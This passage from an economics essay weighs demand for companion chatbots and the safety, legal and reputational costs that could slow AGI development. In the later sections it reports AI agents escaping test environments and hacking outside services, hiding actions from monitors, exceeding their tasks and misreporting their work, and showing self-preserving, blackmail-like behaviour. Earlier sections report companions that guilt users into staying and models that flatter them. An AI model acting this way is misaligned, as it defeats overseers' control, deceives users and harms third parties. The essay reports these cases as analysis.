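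The dispute matters a great deal for safety but much less for demand. If the sceptic is right, the objection that nobody wants a machine with its own goals gives employers no reason to refuse an agent. If the sceptic is wrong, employers may get goals they didn't want along with the work. Even then, most would refuse the agent only if they knew about the goals and could buy the same work without them.

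## Demand for companions with apparent opinions

Some customers pay for a machine's apparent wishes, which an employer may only put up with for the sake of its work. These customers use companions, AI products for conversation and relationships. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining companion chatbot* that a companion has a lasting character and remembers its user, whereas a general assistant answers a question and the session closes. A companion can seem pleased to see somebody, sulk after an argument or insist that a film was overrated. If enough people pay for this, the claim that nobody wants a machine with its own opinions is wrong, at least for apparent opinions.

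### How a product gets a personality

Someone has to write a companion's character before users can talk to it. On Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, users choose a character's name, voice, description and greeting and can publish the character for others to talk to, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. Software typically places such a description before the conversation, and a language model writes each reply to fit it. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Ani, an animated companion, and users soon published what they said were its instructions, which were to play an extremely jealous girlfriend who expected constant adoration. If they were genuine, Ani's jealousy came from a few lines of text that an employee could have changed in a minute.

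Memory makes the character seem to care about a particular person. After a conversation, the software might store a note that the user's sister is getting married on 4 June. Later that month, it retrieves the note and adds it to the model's input, and the character asks how the wedding went. The model itself doesn't need to change between the two conversations.

Developers can also train the model on what users like, by asking them to rate replies or measuring how long they keep talking. Microsoft launched Xiaoice, a Chinese companion, in 2014, and its engineers judged it by the average number of exchanges per conversation. By 2018 they had raised the average to 23.

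None of these methods requires an opinion or goal that steers behaviour outside the conversation. A companion that can only write replies may claim to be jealous of its user's partner, but it cannot cancel the couple's restaurant booking. If a developer gave the same character control of the user's calendar, a model playing a jealous girlfriend might cancel the booking because the character would, and the effect on the couple would be much the same whether or not the jealousy was real.

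A developer's wish to keep users talking shapes a companion's behaviour today more clearly than any other goal. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as making them feel guilty for leaving so soon. In experiments, such replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, so time spent with a companion can overstate how much its users want it.

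### Users and revenue

Companion apps took in $150 million on phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Sensor Tower's *State of AI Apps in APAC 2026 Report* (2026) gives the same figure but is about Asia and the Pacific, so the worldwide total may be higher. Digital Magazin's *KI-Companion-Apps 2026* (2026) repeats a much lower estimate, that companion apps would earn $120 million in all of 2025. Revenue may have grown quickly since then, but the two counts probably also cover different apps.

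The following table compares companions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The figures for Replika, an American companion app launched in 2017, are the least reliable because Digital Magazin gives no source for them.

| Product | Users | Revenue at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, 2026 | About 12 million active | About $64 million |
| Replika | Over 40 million registered, about 500,000 paying | $35 million, if subscribers pay $70 a year |
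| Xiaoice | 660 million from 2014 to 2018, by Microsoft's count | No recent figure |
| xAI's companions | No separate figure | Part of xAI's subscription income |
| All companion apps on phones, early 2026 | No reliable total | About $600 million |
| Claude Code, February 2026 | No comparable figure | Over $2.5 billion |

One coding product was therefore earning about four times as much as all the companion apps in Sensor Tower's count. That count leaves out payments on websites, which matter for sexual companions that app stores restrict, but the apps' true total would have to be about four times as high to match the coding product's revenue.

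In *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, Moore (2026) used American card payments to show that the 10% of consumers who spent the most on AI accounted for about half of all spending, and that they disproportionately bought coding, productivity and creative tools. Moore works for Andreessen Horowitz, which led Character.AI's 2023 funding round and so had no obvious reason to play down the demand for companions.

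### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI was worth $1 billion in 2023, when it raised $150 million. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with around 12 million active users and losses of $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. PYMNTS reports that it spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August, or $7 million a month, while earning just over $5.3 million a month. Computing alone came to about 58 cents a month for each active user, more than the 44 cents the company earned.

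Families sued Character.ai over children who killed or harmed themselves after using its chatbots, and the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of these cases in early 2026. Kentucky and Pennsylvania also sued, as CBS News recounts in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company admitted its business was unsustainable even without its legal costs.

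Koebler treats this as evidence against the economics of AI in general, but a comparison with Anthropic suggests that the problem lies more with companions. Anthropic earned almost $7 for every dollar it spent serving customers in the first half of 2026, whereas Character.AI earned about 76 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. Character.AI's computing bill may have included some research, but that could hardly explain a ninefold difference. A programmer's employer will pay for a long session with an agent because it saves expensive labour. A long conversation with a companion also costs its developer money, but often brings in no extra revenue, because most users pay nothing and subscribers usually pay a fixed fee.

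In December a new company, Smirks and Pangs, won the auction for Character.ai's app, brand and AI models. It bid $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Character.ai's own announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), valued the bid at more than $32 million including other benefits. Disney offered another $20 million, mainly for a licence to the technology. Both sales needed a judge's approval.

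Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders. That is more than 80 times what Smirks and Pangs bid for the app two years later, although by then the business had lost its founders, barred teenagers from its chatbots and been sued many times. In March 2024 Microsoft made a similar deal with Inflection, a start-up whose friendly chatbot Pi had about a million daily users. It hired most of Inflection's staff and reportedly paid $650 million, mostly to license its models. Companions attracted investment in both companies, but the most valuable result was a team able to build general models.

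### Companionship on ChatGPT and Claude

People can also treat a general chatbot as a friend. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study for OpenAI, classified messages by topic from a sample of about 1.1 million conversations. A language model read each sampled message, with some of the conversation before it, and chose a topic from a fixed list. No member of the team saw what users had written, according to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School.

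Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%. *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, written by a co-author of the study, contrasts this with a *Harvard Business Review* article that called therapy and companionship the leading use of generative AI. That article relied on posts in online forums, where people are much more likely to describe falling in love with a chatbot than asking it to shorten an email.

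Even 1.9% of ChatGPT's messages is almost 48 million a day, based on United Nations University's total of 2.5 billion. The classification could also miss some companionship. For example, a lonely user who asks ChatGPT for a recipe every evening, partly for the company, would count as seeking practical guidance.

*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of about 4.46 million conversations on Anthropic's free and Pro services were "affective". Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Claude classified each conversation as a whole by its purpose, using written definitions. A conversation counted as affective if the user was talking to Claude personally because of an emotional or psychological need, for example for advice about a partner, coaching, counselling, companionship or sexual role-play. Requests to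 write fiction did not count.

The two results are similar, but the Claude study counts conversations and the ChatGPT study samples messages. If someone wrote 200 messages to Claude as a friend in one conversation, they would count once, while on ChatGPT each of those messages could be sampled. Anthropic also says that it did not design Claude for emotional support, and neither study includes companion apps. The studies are good evidence that companionship is a small part of the demand for general chatbots, but they are weak evidence of how many people want a companion.

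Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports Anthropic's observation that when users came for advice about a personal problem, long conversations occasionally turned into companionship. A developer that sells only an assistant may therefore gain some companion users without trying.

Young people may be more interested in AI companions. A survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that 72% had used one at least once. Only 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Many of the other users were presumably curious or wanted entertainment, and they may be quicker to leave when the novelty wears off or they have to pay for a subscription.

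### Loneliness and dependence

Companions seem to help with loneliness for a while. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024), people talked to a companion, talked to another person, watched YouTube or did nothing, and reported how lonely they felt. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and the other two activities did not reduce it. People also underestimated how much the companion would help, so some who would benefit may never try one.

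In another experiment, people who used a companion for a week became less lonely. The control group's loneliness also fell, so the companion does not explain the whole improvement. A further study found that "feeling heard" accounted for more of the benefit than how well the chatbot performed. If this is right, a developer could gain more by making replies attentive than by making them more intelligent.

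The human conversations in these experiments were with strangers, which is a lower bar than conversations with friends. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes another experiment, in which texting a randomly assigned person every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion. That comparison somewhat favored the human pairs, because they had met briefly beforehand and the companion may have lacked a memory of earlier conversations. None of these experiments shows what happens over years. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that companions might be particularly useful to people whose disabilities make social life difficult, but warns that they can create dependence.

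OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied dependence on chatbots in a four-week trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) report randomly assigning 981 people to one of three chatbots (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The nine resulting groups had around 109 people each, and participants sent over 300,000 messages in total, or about 11 per person per day. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that each participant received $100 and answered questionnaires that scored loneliness from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence from 1 to 5.

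Voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence more than text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those with open-ended conversations, but tended to be less dependent. Among heavy users, discussing non-personal topics was associated with more dependence, so companies may not avoid attachment by selling only practical help.

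Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. However, the researchers did not decide how much each person used the chatbot, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one makes people lonelier overall.

Users' dependence on companions can strengthen a developer's incentive to build them, even if it harms the users, because a person who feels unable to leave keeps paying. The private return on a companion can therefore exceed the social return.

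### A taste for agreement

People who say they want a companion with opinions may want one that shares theirs. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

Two experiments with 1,604 participants tested the effects of flattering chatbots. In one, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering one became less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced that they had been right. Yet participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. No participant had to pay, however, and a preference after one conversation might fade as people learned that the chatbot praised everything.

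Training on ratings can turn even a mild taste for agreement into near-constant flattery. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a flattering or a frank reply, and users prefer the flattering one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In a common method of training, the odds of a flattering reply afterwards are

starting odds × (odds that users prefer it)^(1/β)

where β is a setting that limits how far training may move the model from its starting behaviour. With β at 0.5, the odds become 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, so the model flatters users 69% of the time. With β at 0.1, they become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it flatters them 98% of the time. The 40% of choices that went to frankness have almost no effect on the product.

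In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model far too flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check.

Flattery makes an opinion nearly useless as information. Suppose half of a user's business plans are good. If a companion praises 95% of the good plans and 90% of the bad ones, a plan it praises has only a 51% chance of being good. If a second companion praises 90% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones, that chance is 82%. Someone deciding whether to borrow money for a plan should pay more for the second companion, though someone who wants cheering up after a bad day may prefer the first.

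There is some demand for disagreement. In October 2025 Microsoft introduced a style for its Copilot assistant called Real Talk, designed to challenge the user's assumptions. Developers can make such a style optional, so that it serves users who want disagreement without annoying the rest. But the experiments suggest that customers who ask for independent opinions often prefer a product without them, so the demand for apparent opinions is a weak reason to build a machine with real ones.

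### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested online. Some complained that they had lost a tool they knew how to use, but others wrote as if they had lost a friend and called the new model cold. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Altman said that people's attachment to particular models seemed stronger than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology.

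OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite another campaign to save it. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That percentage understates the group's importance, because only subscribers could choose GPT-4o. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its 900 million weekly users, the group was 900,000 people, or nearly 2% of its 50 million subscribers. If it meant 0.1% of daily users, the group was smaller.

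The protests are some of the best evidence that people value a particular artificial personality, since users could have switched to a newer model and many paid to keep GPT-4o. They are also evidence against a link between demand for companions and the incentive to build AGI. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at most tasks that AI developers measure, but these users didn't care. A company that depended on their subscriptions would have had little reason to build GPT-5.

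### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and Inflection and ran Microsoft's consumer AI business until March 2026, thinks companies should not build machines that seem conscious. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (August 2025), he listed what such a machine would need, including fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims of having experiences, and an apparent ability to set its own goals. He thought developers could combine all of these within two or three years using existing methods.

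Suleyman saw no evidence that current systems were conscious. He feared that people would believe they were anyway, and would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship while human beings and animals still lacked protection. He also feared that some users would lose touch with reality or with other people. He therefore wanted developers to stop their products from claiming feelings or desires, and to build in reminders that users are talking to a machine. Dennett raised a similar objection to artificial colleagues, but he was concerned with real conscious agents rather than convincing imitations.

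Suleyman had called the study of AI welfare premature and dangerous. Larissa Schiavo of Eleos, a research group that studies whether AI systems could have welfare, replied that companies can do this research and protect users from delusion at the same time. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues are less confident than Suleyman that AI systems lack consciousness. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), they argued that there is a realistic chance of conscious AI in the near future. If they are right, training every model to deny having experiences could hide a real problem. But a model's claims to have experiences are already poor evidence, since it may only be imitating its training data, so little evidence might be lost.

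Suleyman's proposal is also commercially difficult, because claims of affection are part of what companion users pay for, and a company that removed them would lose some of those users to a rival that didn't. Suleyman wrote that seemingly conscious AI would arise only if somebody chose to engineer it. His warning against doing so makes sense only if he expects companies to be tempted, and as a former maker of companions he is in a good position to judge. Microsoft can decline because it sells office software, whereas a company like Replika has little to sell besides companions.

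### Laws in California and China

California's companion law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

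The reminders will probably drive away few adult customers, because nearly everyone who pays for a companion already knows that it is a machine. Liability matters more, because anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 10,000 users each won a claim for one violation, the company would owe at least $10 million, nearly two months of Character.AI's revenue before its bankruptcy.

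The law exempts chatbots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A firm can therefore avoid it by selling a narrow assistant, such as one that discusses only invoices, while a general chatbot with a warm manner and a long memory may be covered. This makes general chatbots slightly more expensive to offer, but hardly enough to influence a company that earns billions of dollars from workplace use.

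China's rules on human-like AI services came into force in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 regulated how companions work much more extensively than California's law. It barred developers from designing services with the goal of replacing human contact or creating dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before a minor used a service for emotional companionship, and separate consent before a company trained its models on users' sensitive conversations. A developer under such terms could still write a character and give it memories, but would have less freedom to improve it by learning what keeps people talking.

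The draft also required a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. At Character.AI's rate of 44 cents per user, a service with 100,000 users would take in $44,000 a month, so the assessment could be a serious expense for a start-up but a trivial one for a large technology company. Such rules favour companies that already sell something else and offer a companion as only one feature of a general product.

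### Whether a companion needs general intelligence

People have become attached to very simple programs. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, which picked out keywords in what the user typed and turned them into questions, as a therapist might. His secretary, who had watched him write the program, soon asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The chatbot Xiaoice attracted hundreds of millions of users before modern language models. It took many of its replies from a database of human conversations and had over 200 separate skills, such as writing poems and commenting on photographs. In Drexler's terms, it might be described as a collection of specialised services presented as a single character.

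Users also help maintain the illusion. A companion's user wants the conversation to go well and can forgive a mistake or explain it away, whereas a judge in Alan Turing's imitation game tries to expose the machine. And computing costs give companies like Character.AI a strong reason to use the smallest model their customers will accept.

On the other hand, a companion that serves as a friend has to be able to talk about anything. In one evening a user might mention a quarrel at work, a mother's diagnosis and a plan to move to Portugal, and a companion that could discuss only feelings would soon seem stupid. A companion also has to remember which of a thousand earlier conversations mattered and stay in character for years. Character.AI's experience suggests that users notice quality. According to Koebler, the company made its product worse to save money, and this did not rescue the business.

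Useful opinions are harder still to produce. A one-line instruction can make a companion call a business plan bad, but judging the plan correctly requires some knowledge of the product, the customers and the founder. A companion whose judgement people could trust on most matters would need much of what the definitions of AGI require. Demand for such a companion would be a real incentive to build AGI, but most of the companion's value would come from good advice, which customers could also get from an assistant without a personality.

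The companions people buy now need broad conversation, which language models already provide. They need much less of the long-range planning and reliable judgement that those models still lack. Their makers can rent a general model or download an open one. The companion apps in Sensor Tower's count together earn about $600 million a year. At that rate, they would take more than 16 years to earn what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so they could not fund a better model even if their users wanted a companion that told them when they were wrong.

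## Dangers, laws and public opposition as costs to developers

Developers might decline to build AGI, however much customers would pay for it, if they thought it could kill them. The heads of the leading companies warn that their own systems could escape human control. But Katja Grace argued in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that people who care about humanity's survival can still have reason to endanger it, because they get the benefits while others bear most of the risk.

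In one of her examples, a client can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. The client believes that AI lawyers are gradually taking power from humanity, but one customer adds very little to the problem, so refusing the AI lawyer means paying $9,900 more for almost no benefit. In another example, someone must decide whether to deploy the largest model so far, which has a 1% chance of being the one that threatens everyone. If they value humanity's future ten times as much as their career, avoiding that risk is worth a tenth of their career to them, and calling off the project may damage their career by more than that.

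### A small share of a shared risk

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in making it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost the world $1,000 trillion. A developer's owners would bear $2 trillion of this, counting their fortunes and the value they put on their own lives. All developers together create a 5% chance of catastrophe, and this developer's project adds 0.1 of those 5 percentage points. The project would earn $20 billion.

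| What the owners count | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Their own losses from the 0.1 points they add | $2 billion | Go ahead |
| Their own losses, if their project created the whole 5% | $100 billion | Stop |
| Everyone's losses from the 0.1 points they add | $1 trillion | Stop |

The owners would abandon the project if it created all of the risk. But rivals create the other 4.9 percentage points whether or not this developer stops, so the owners weigh a $20 billion gain against a $2 billion cost and go ahead.

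Rivals might also take up some of the abandoned work. If they took up 80% of it at the same risk, stopping would reduce the danger by only 0.02 points, which is worth $400 million to the owners. The race models discussed earlier leave out the cost of a disaster for much the same reason.

Grace expected such situations to be common, partly because a catastrophe might come decades after the decisions that caused it. That assumption looks weaker now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If harm comes that soon, the developer will still exist and have to answer to its customers and the courts.

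### Conscience and rivals

People also act on morals and on concern for their reputation. In the example above, stopping would save the rest of the world about $1 trillion in expected losses, so the owners would stop if they cared about other people's losses even 2% as much as their own. If rivals took up 80% of the work, stopping would save others only $200 billion, and the owners would have to care about others' losses roughly 10% as much as their own.

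Owners who expect rivals to take up all the work if they stop have no such reason to stop, however much they care about other people. If they also think their rivals are less careful, they may feel obliged to continue. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane's *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists this belief among the reasons companies carried on after more than 33,000 people signed a call for a moratorium in 2023.

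A company's staff may have stronger scruples than its owners. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that in late November 2026 many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer release their most powerful internal models safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers who can build such models are hard to replace, so a company has a financial reason to listen to them.

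### OpenAI's pauses

Grace claimed only that knowing about the danger would not reliably remove the incentive, and events in 2026 tested this claim. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then found early signs that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety policy.

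OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. When it published this on 18 August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It continued some other research and its work on products. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, although its policy already committed it to a pause if a model became this dangerous.

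OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure equals about two hours of OpenAI's reported revenue of nearly $70 billion a year. The new monitoring will cost more than the investigation over time, because it adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers. That would add about $20 million to an evaluation that used $100 million of computing.

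On 20 September, OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it set teams of agents to look for ways out of its test environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. OpenAI did not say how much this pause cost either, although it later complained of the competitive disadvantage.

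OpenAI may have had more to repair. In October the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of these could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

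OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model gave up on hard tasks less often than its predecessor, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authorised task or telling users clearly what it had done, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day the cancellation became public. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to train the same underlying model further for later versions. OpenAI therefore lost time and sales but could still use much of what it had paid to develop.

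Danger can evidently change a developer's plans. But OpenAI itself would have borne much of the cost in these cases, so they are compatible with Grace's argument. Companies whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into could sue it, and customers pay less for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The two training pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, and OpenAI ended them once it had improved its own defences, without waiting for its rivals to slow down.

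### Anthropic's dropped pledge and later delay

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. The company argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. This is Grace's coordination problem, and it led Anthropic to drop the promise even though Amodei and others had founded the company with safety in mind.

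Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. On 30 November, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, Amodei announced that it would postpone pre-training from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards and better evidence that the model would behave as intended, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving models to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

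Anthropic has not said what the delay will cost. If the new model would raise sales 20% above their third-quarter level, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion in revenue. The cost would be higher if a rival won customers from Anthropic in that time.

This delay is better evidence of conscience than OpenAI's pauses because no accident forced it. Anthropic had also already given up its formal promise, so the promise was a poor guide to its behavior. But six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company that still intends to build the model.

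### Calls for a common limit

Restraint costs a developer less if its rivals slow down too. In a July 2026 statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, senior employees from several AI companies asked the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Grace, writing from outside the companies, had described the same problem.

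Amodei took up the idea in his essay of 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. An extra year or two, he thought, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that:

- every leading company give outside evaluators the access of an employee, which Anthropic promised to do at once;
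- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress;
- governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states.

Amodei argued that coordination would provide this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which helps explain why a company might call for limits while continuing to compete.

Altman agreed on the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also endorsed the essay, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public. Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the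 proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

On 29 September the companies signed an accord at the White House in which they promised to regulate themselves. The accord is voluntary, so breaking it carries no legal penalty. When Amodei, Altman and Brockman renewed their calls for common limits on 30 November, Congress had still not passed a law imposing them.

Cooperating without a law also carries legal risk for developers. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, claiming that public statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement to offer customers less. According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), the law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks companies can legally test safety together and share warnings, but that a pact to slow innovation would be close to the kind of deal that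 competition law most clearly forbids.

American law triples the damages in antitrust cases. If 10 million subscribers each paid $240 a year and received 10% less value because of an agreement between companies, they would lose $240 million a year and could claim $720 million for each year. They would first have to prove that messages of support on social media amounted to an agreement. The threat of a lawsuit may still discourage companies from arranging a joint slowdown, which would make each of them more willing to stop.

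### Fines

The European Union's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of turnover is about 11 days of sales. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. OpenAI's maximum would be about the same, if reports of its revenue are right.

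A $2 billion fine would be twice Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, but would equal only about 19 days of its recent computing costs. For developers with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, which would be less than 1% of the money investors have put into Safe Superintelligence.

Fines of this size may not be enough to make a developer wait. Suppose a required test would delay a model by six weeks and cost $1.6 billion, as in the example above. If skipping the test carried a 50% chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine would be $1 billion, less than the cost of the test. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which could cost far more than a fine. If Anthropic made a fifth of its sales in Europe, losing those sales for a year would cost almost $14 billion.

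State penalties in the United States are much smaller. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and disclose how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require an independent audit. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Bad publicity after a violation would probably cost a large developer more than either state's penalties.

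### Liability

Courts can award victims far more than these fines, but no company can pay more than it has. A developer worth $1.5 trillion could in principle pay for an attack that did $300 billion of damage, but it could cover at most 15% of the damage if its system caused $10 trillion worth. After human extinction, no one could sue. Liability therefore deters large accidents better than the catastrophes that worry people most.

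A court order could affect a developer sooner than a claim for damages. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 and later sought an injunction to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. If a judge granted the injunction, OpenAI could lose sales to its rivals while it waited for the checks.

Investors have so far accepted these risks. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models could show "self-preserving behaviors", including some that resembled blackmail, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The company still sold its shares for more than it had first asked.

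### Audits and waiting periods

On 30 November, Amodei called for federal laws requiring risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside each company, and for government power to block dangerous training or releases. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one.

Fifty evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, or about three hours of Anthropic's revenue. The wait could matter much more to a company that relies on its models for research. If each generation took 180 days to develop and the law added a full 90 days, the company would produce about four generations in three years instead of six. The actual delay would probably be shorter because staff could keep working with older models in the meantime. Since American rivals would have to wait too, a developer would lose less of its lead under the rule than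 by pausing alone.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large developers can absorb the fixed cost of audits more easily than small ones. The $25 million for evaluators would be a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that makes $100 million in sales. This gives Amodei a possible selfish motive for proposing audits, but it explains the waiting period less well, because a wait would most hurt companies whose models already speed up their research. Safety advocates also argue that small models can be dangerous, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

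### Public opinion

Most Americans would apparently welcome some restraint. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

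These opinions do developers little harm unless people also change how they vote or what they buy. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but 39% trusted neither party more than the other on the issue, so voters who wanted stricter rules had no obvious party to choose. The poll did not ask people to weigh a slowdown against cheaper services or a better model. Many ChatGPT users may worry about AI but use it anyway, like Grace's client, who shares that worry and still hires the $100 lawyer.

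Local opposition to data centres may become a bigger obstacle for developers. Data centres were a prominent issue in several major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. A town that refuses permission for a data centre can delay a developer that is already short of computing power, even if Congress never passes a law.

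## How the strength of incentives changes forecasts of AGI

Forecasters who think AGI depends mainly on computing power expect it sooner when investment rises, while those who think something else is missing give investment less weight. By the same reasoning, a town that turns away a data centre delays AGI only if developers needed the extra computing power to build it.

### From spending to capability and back

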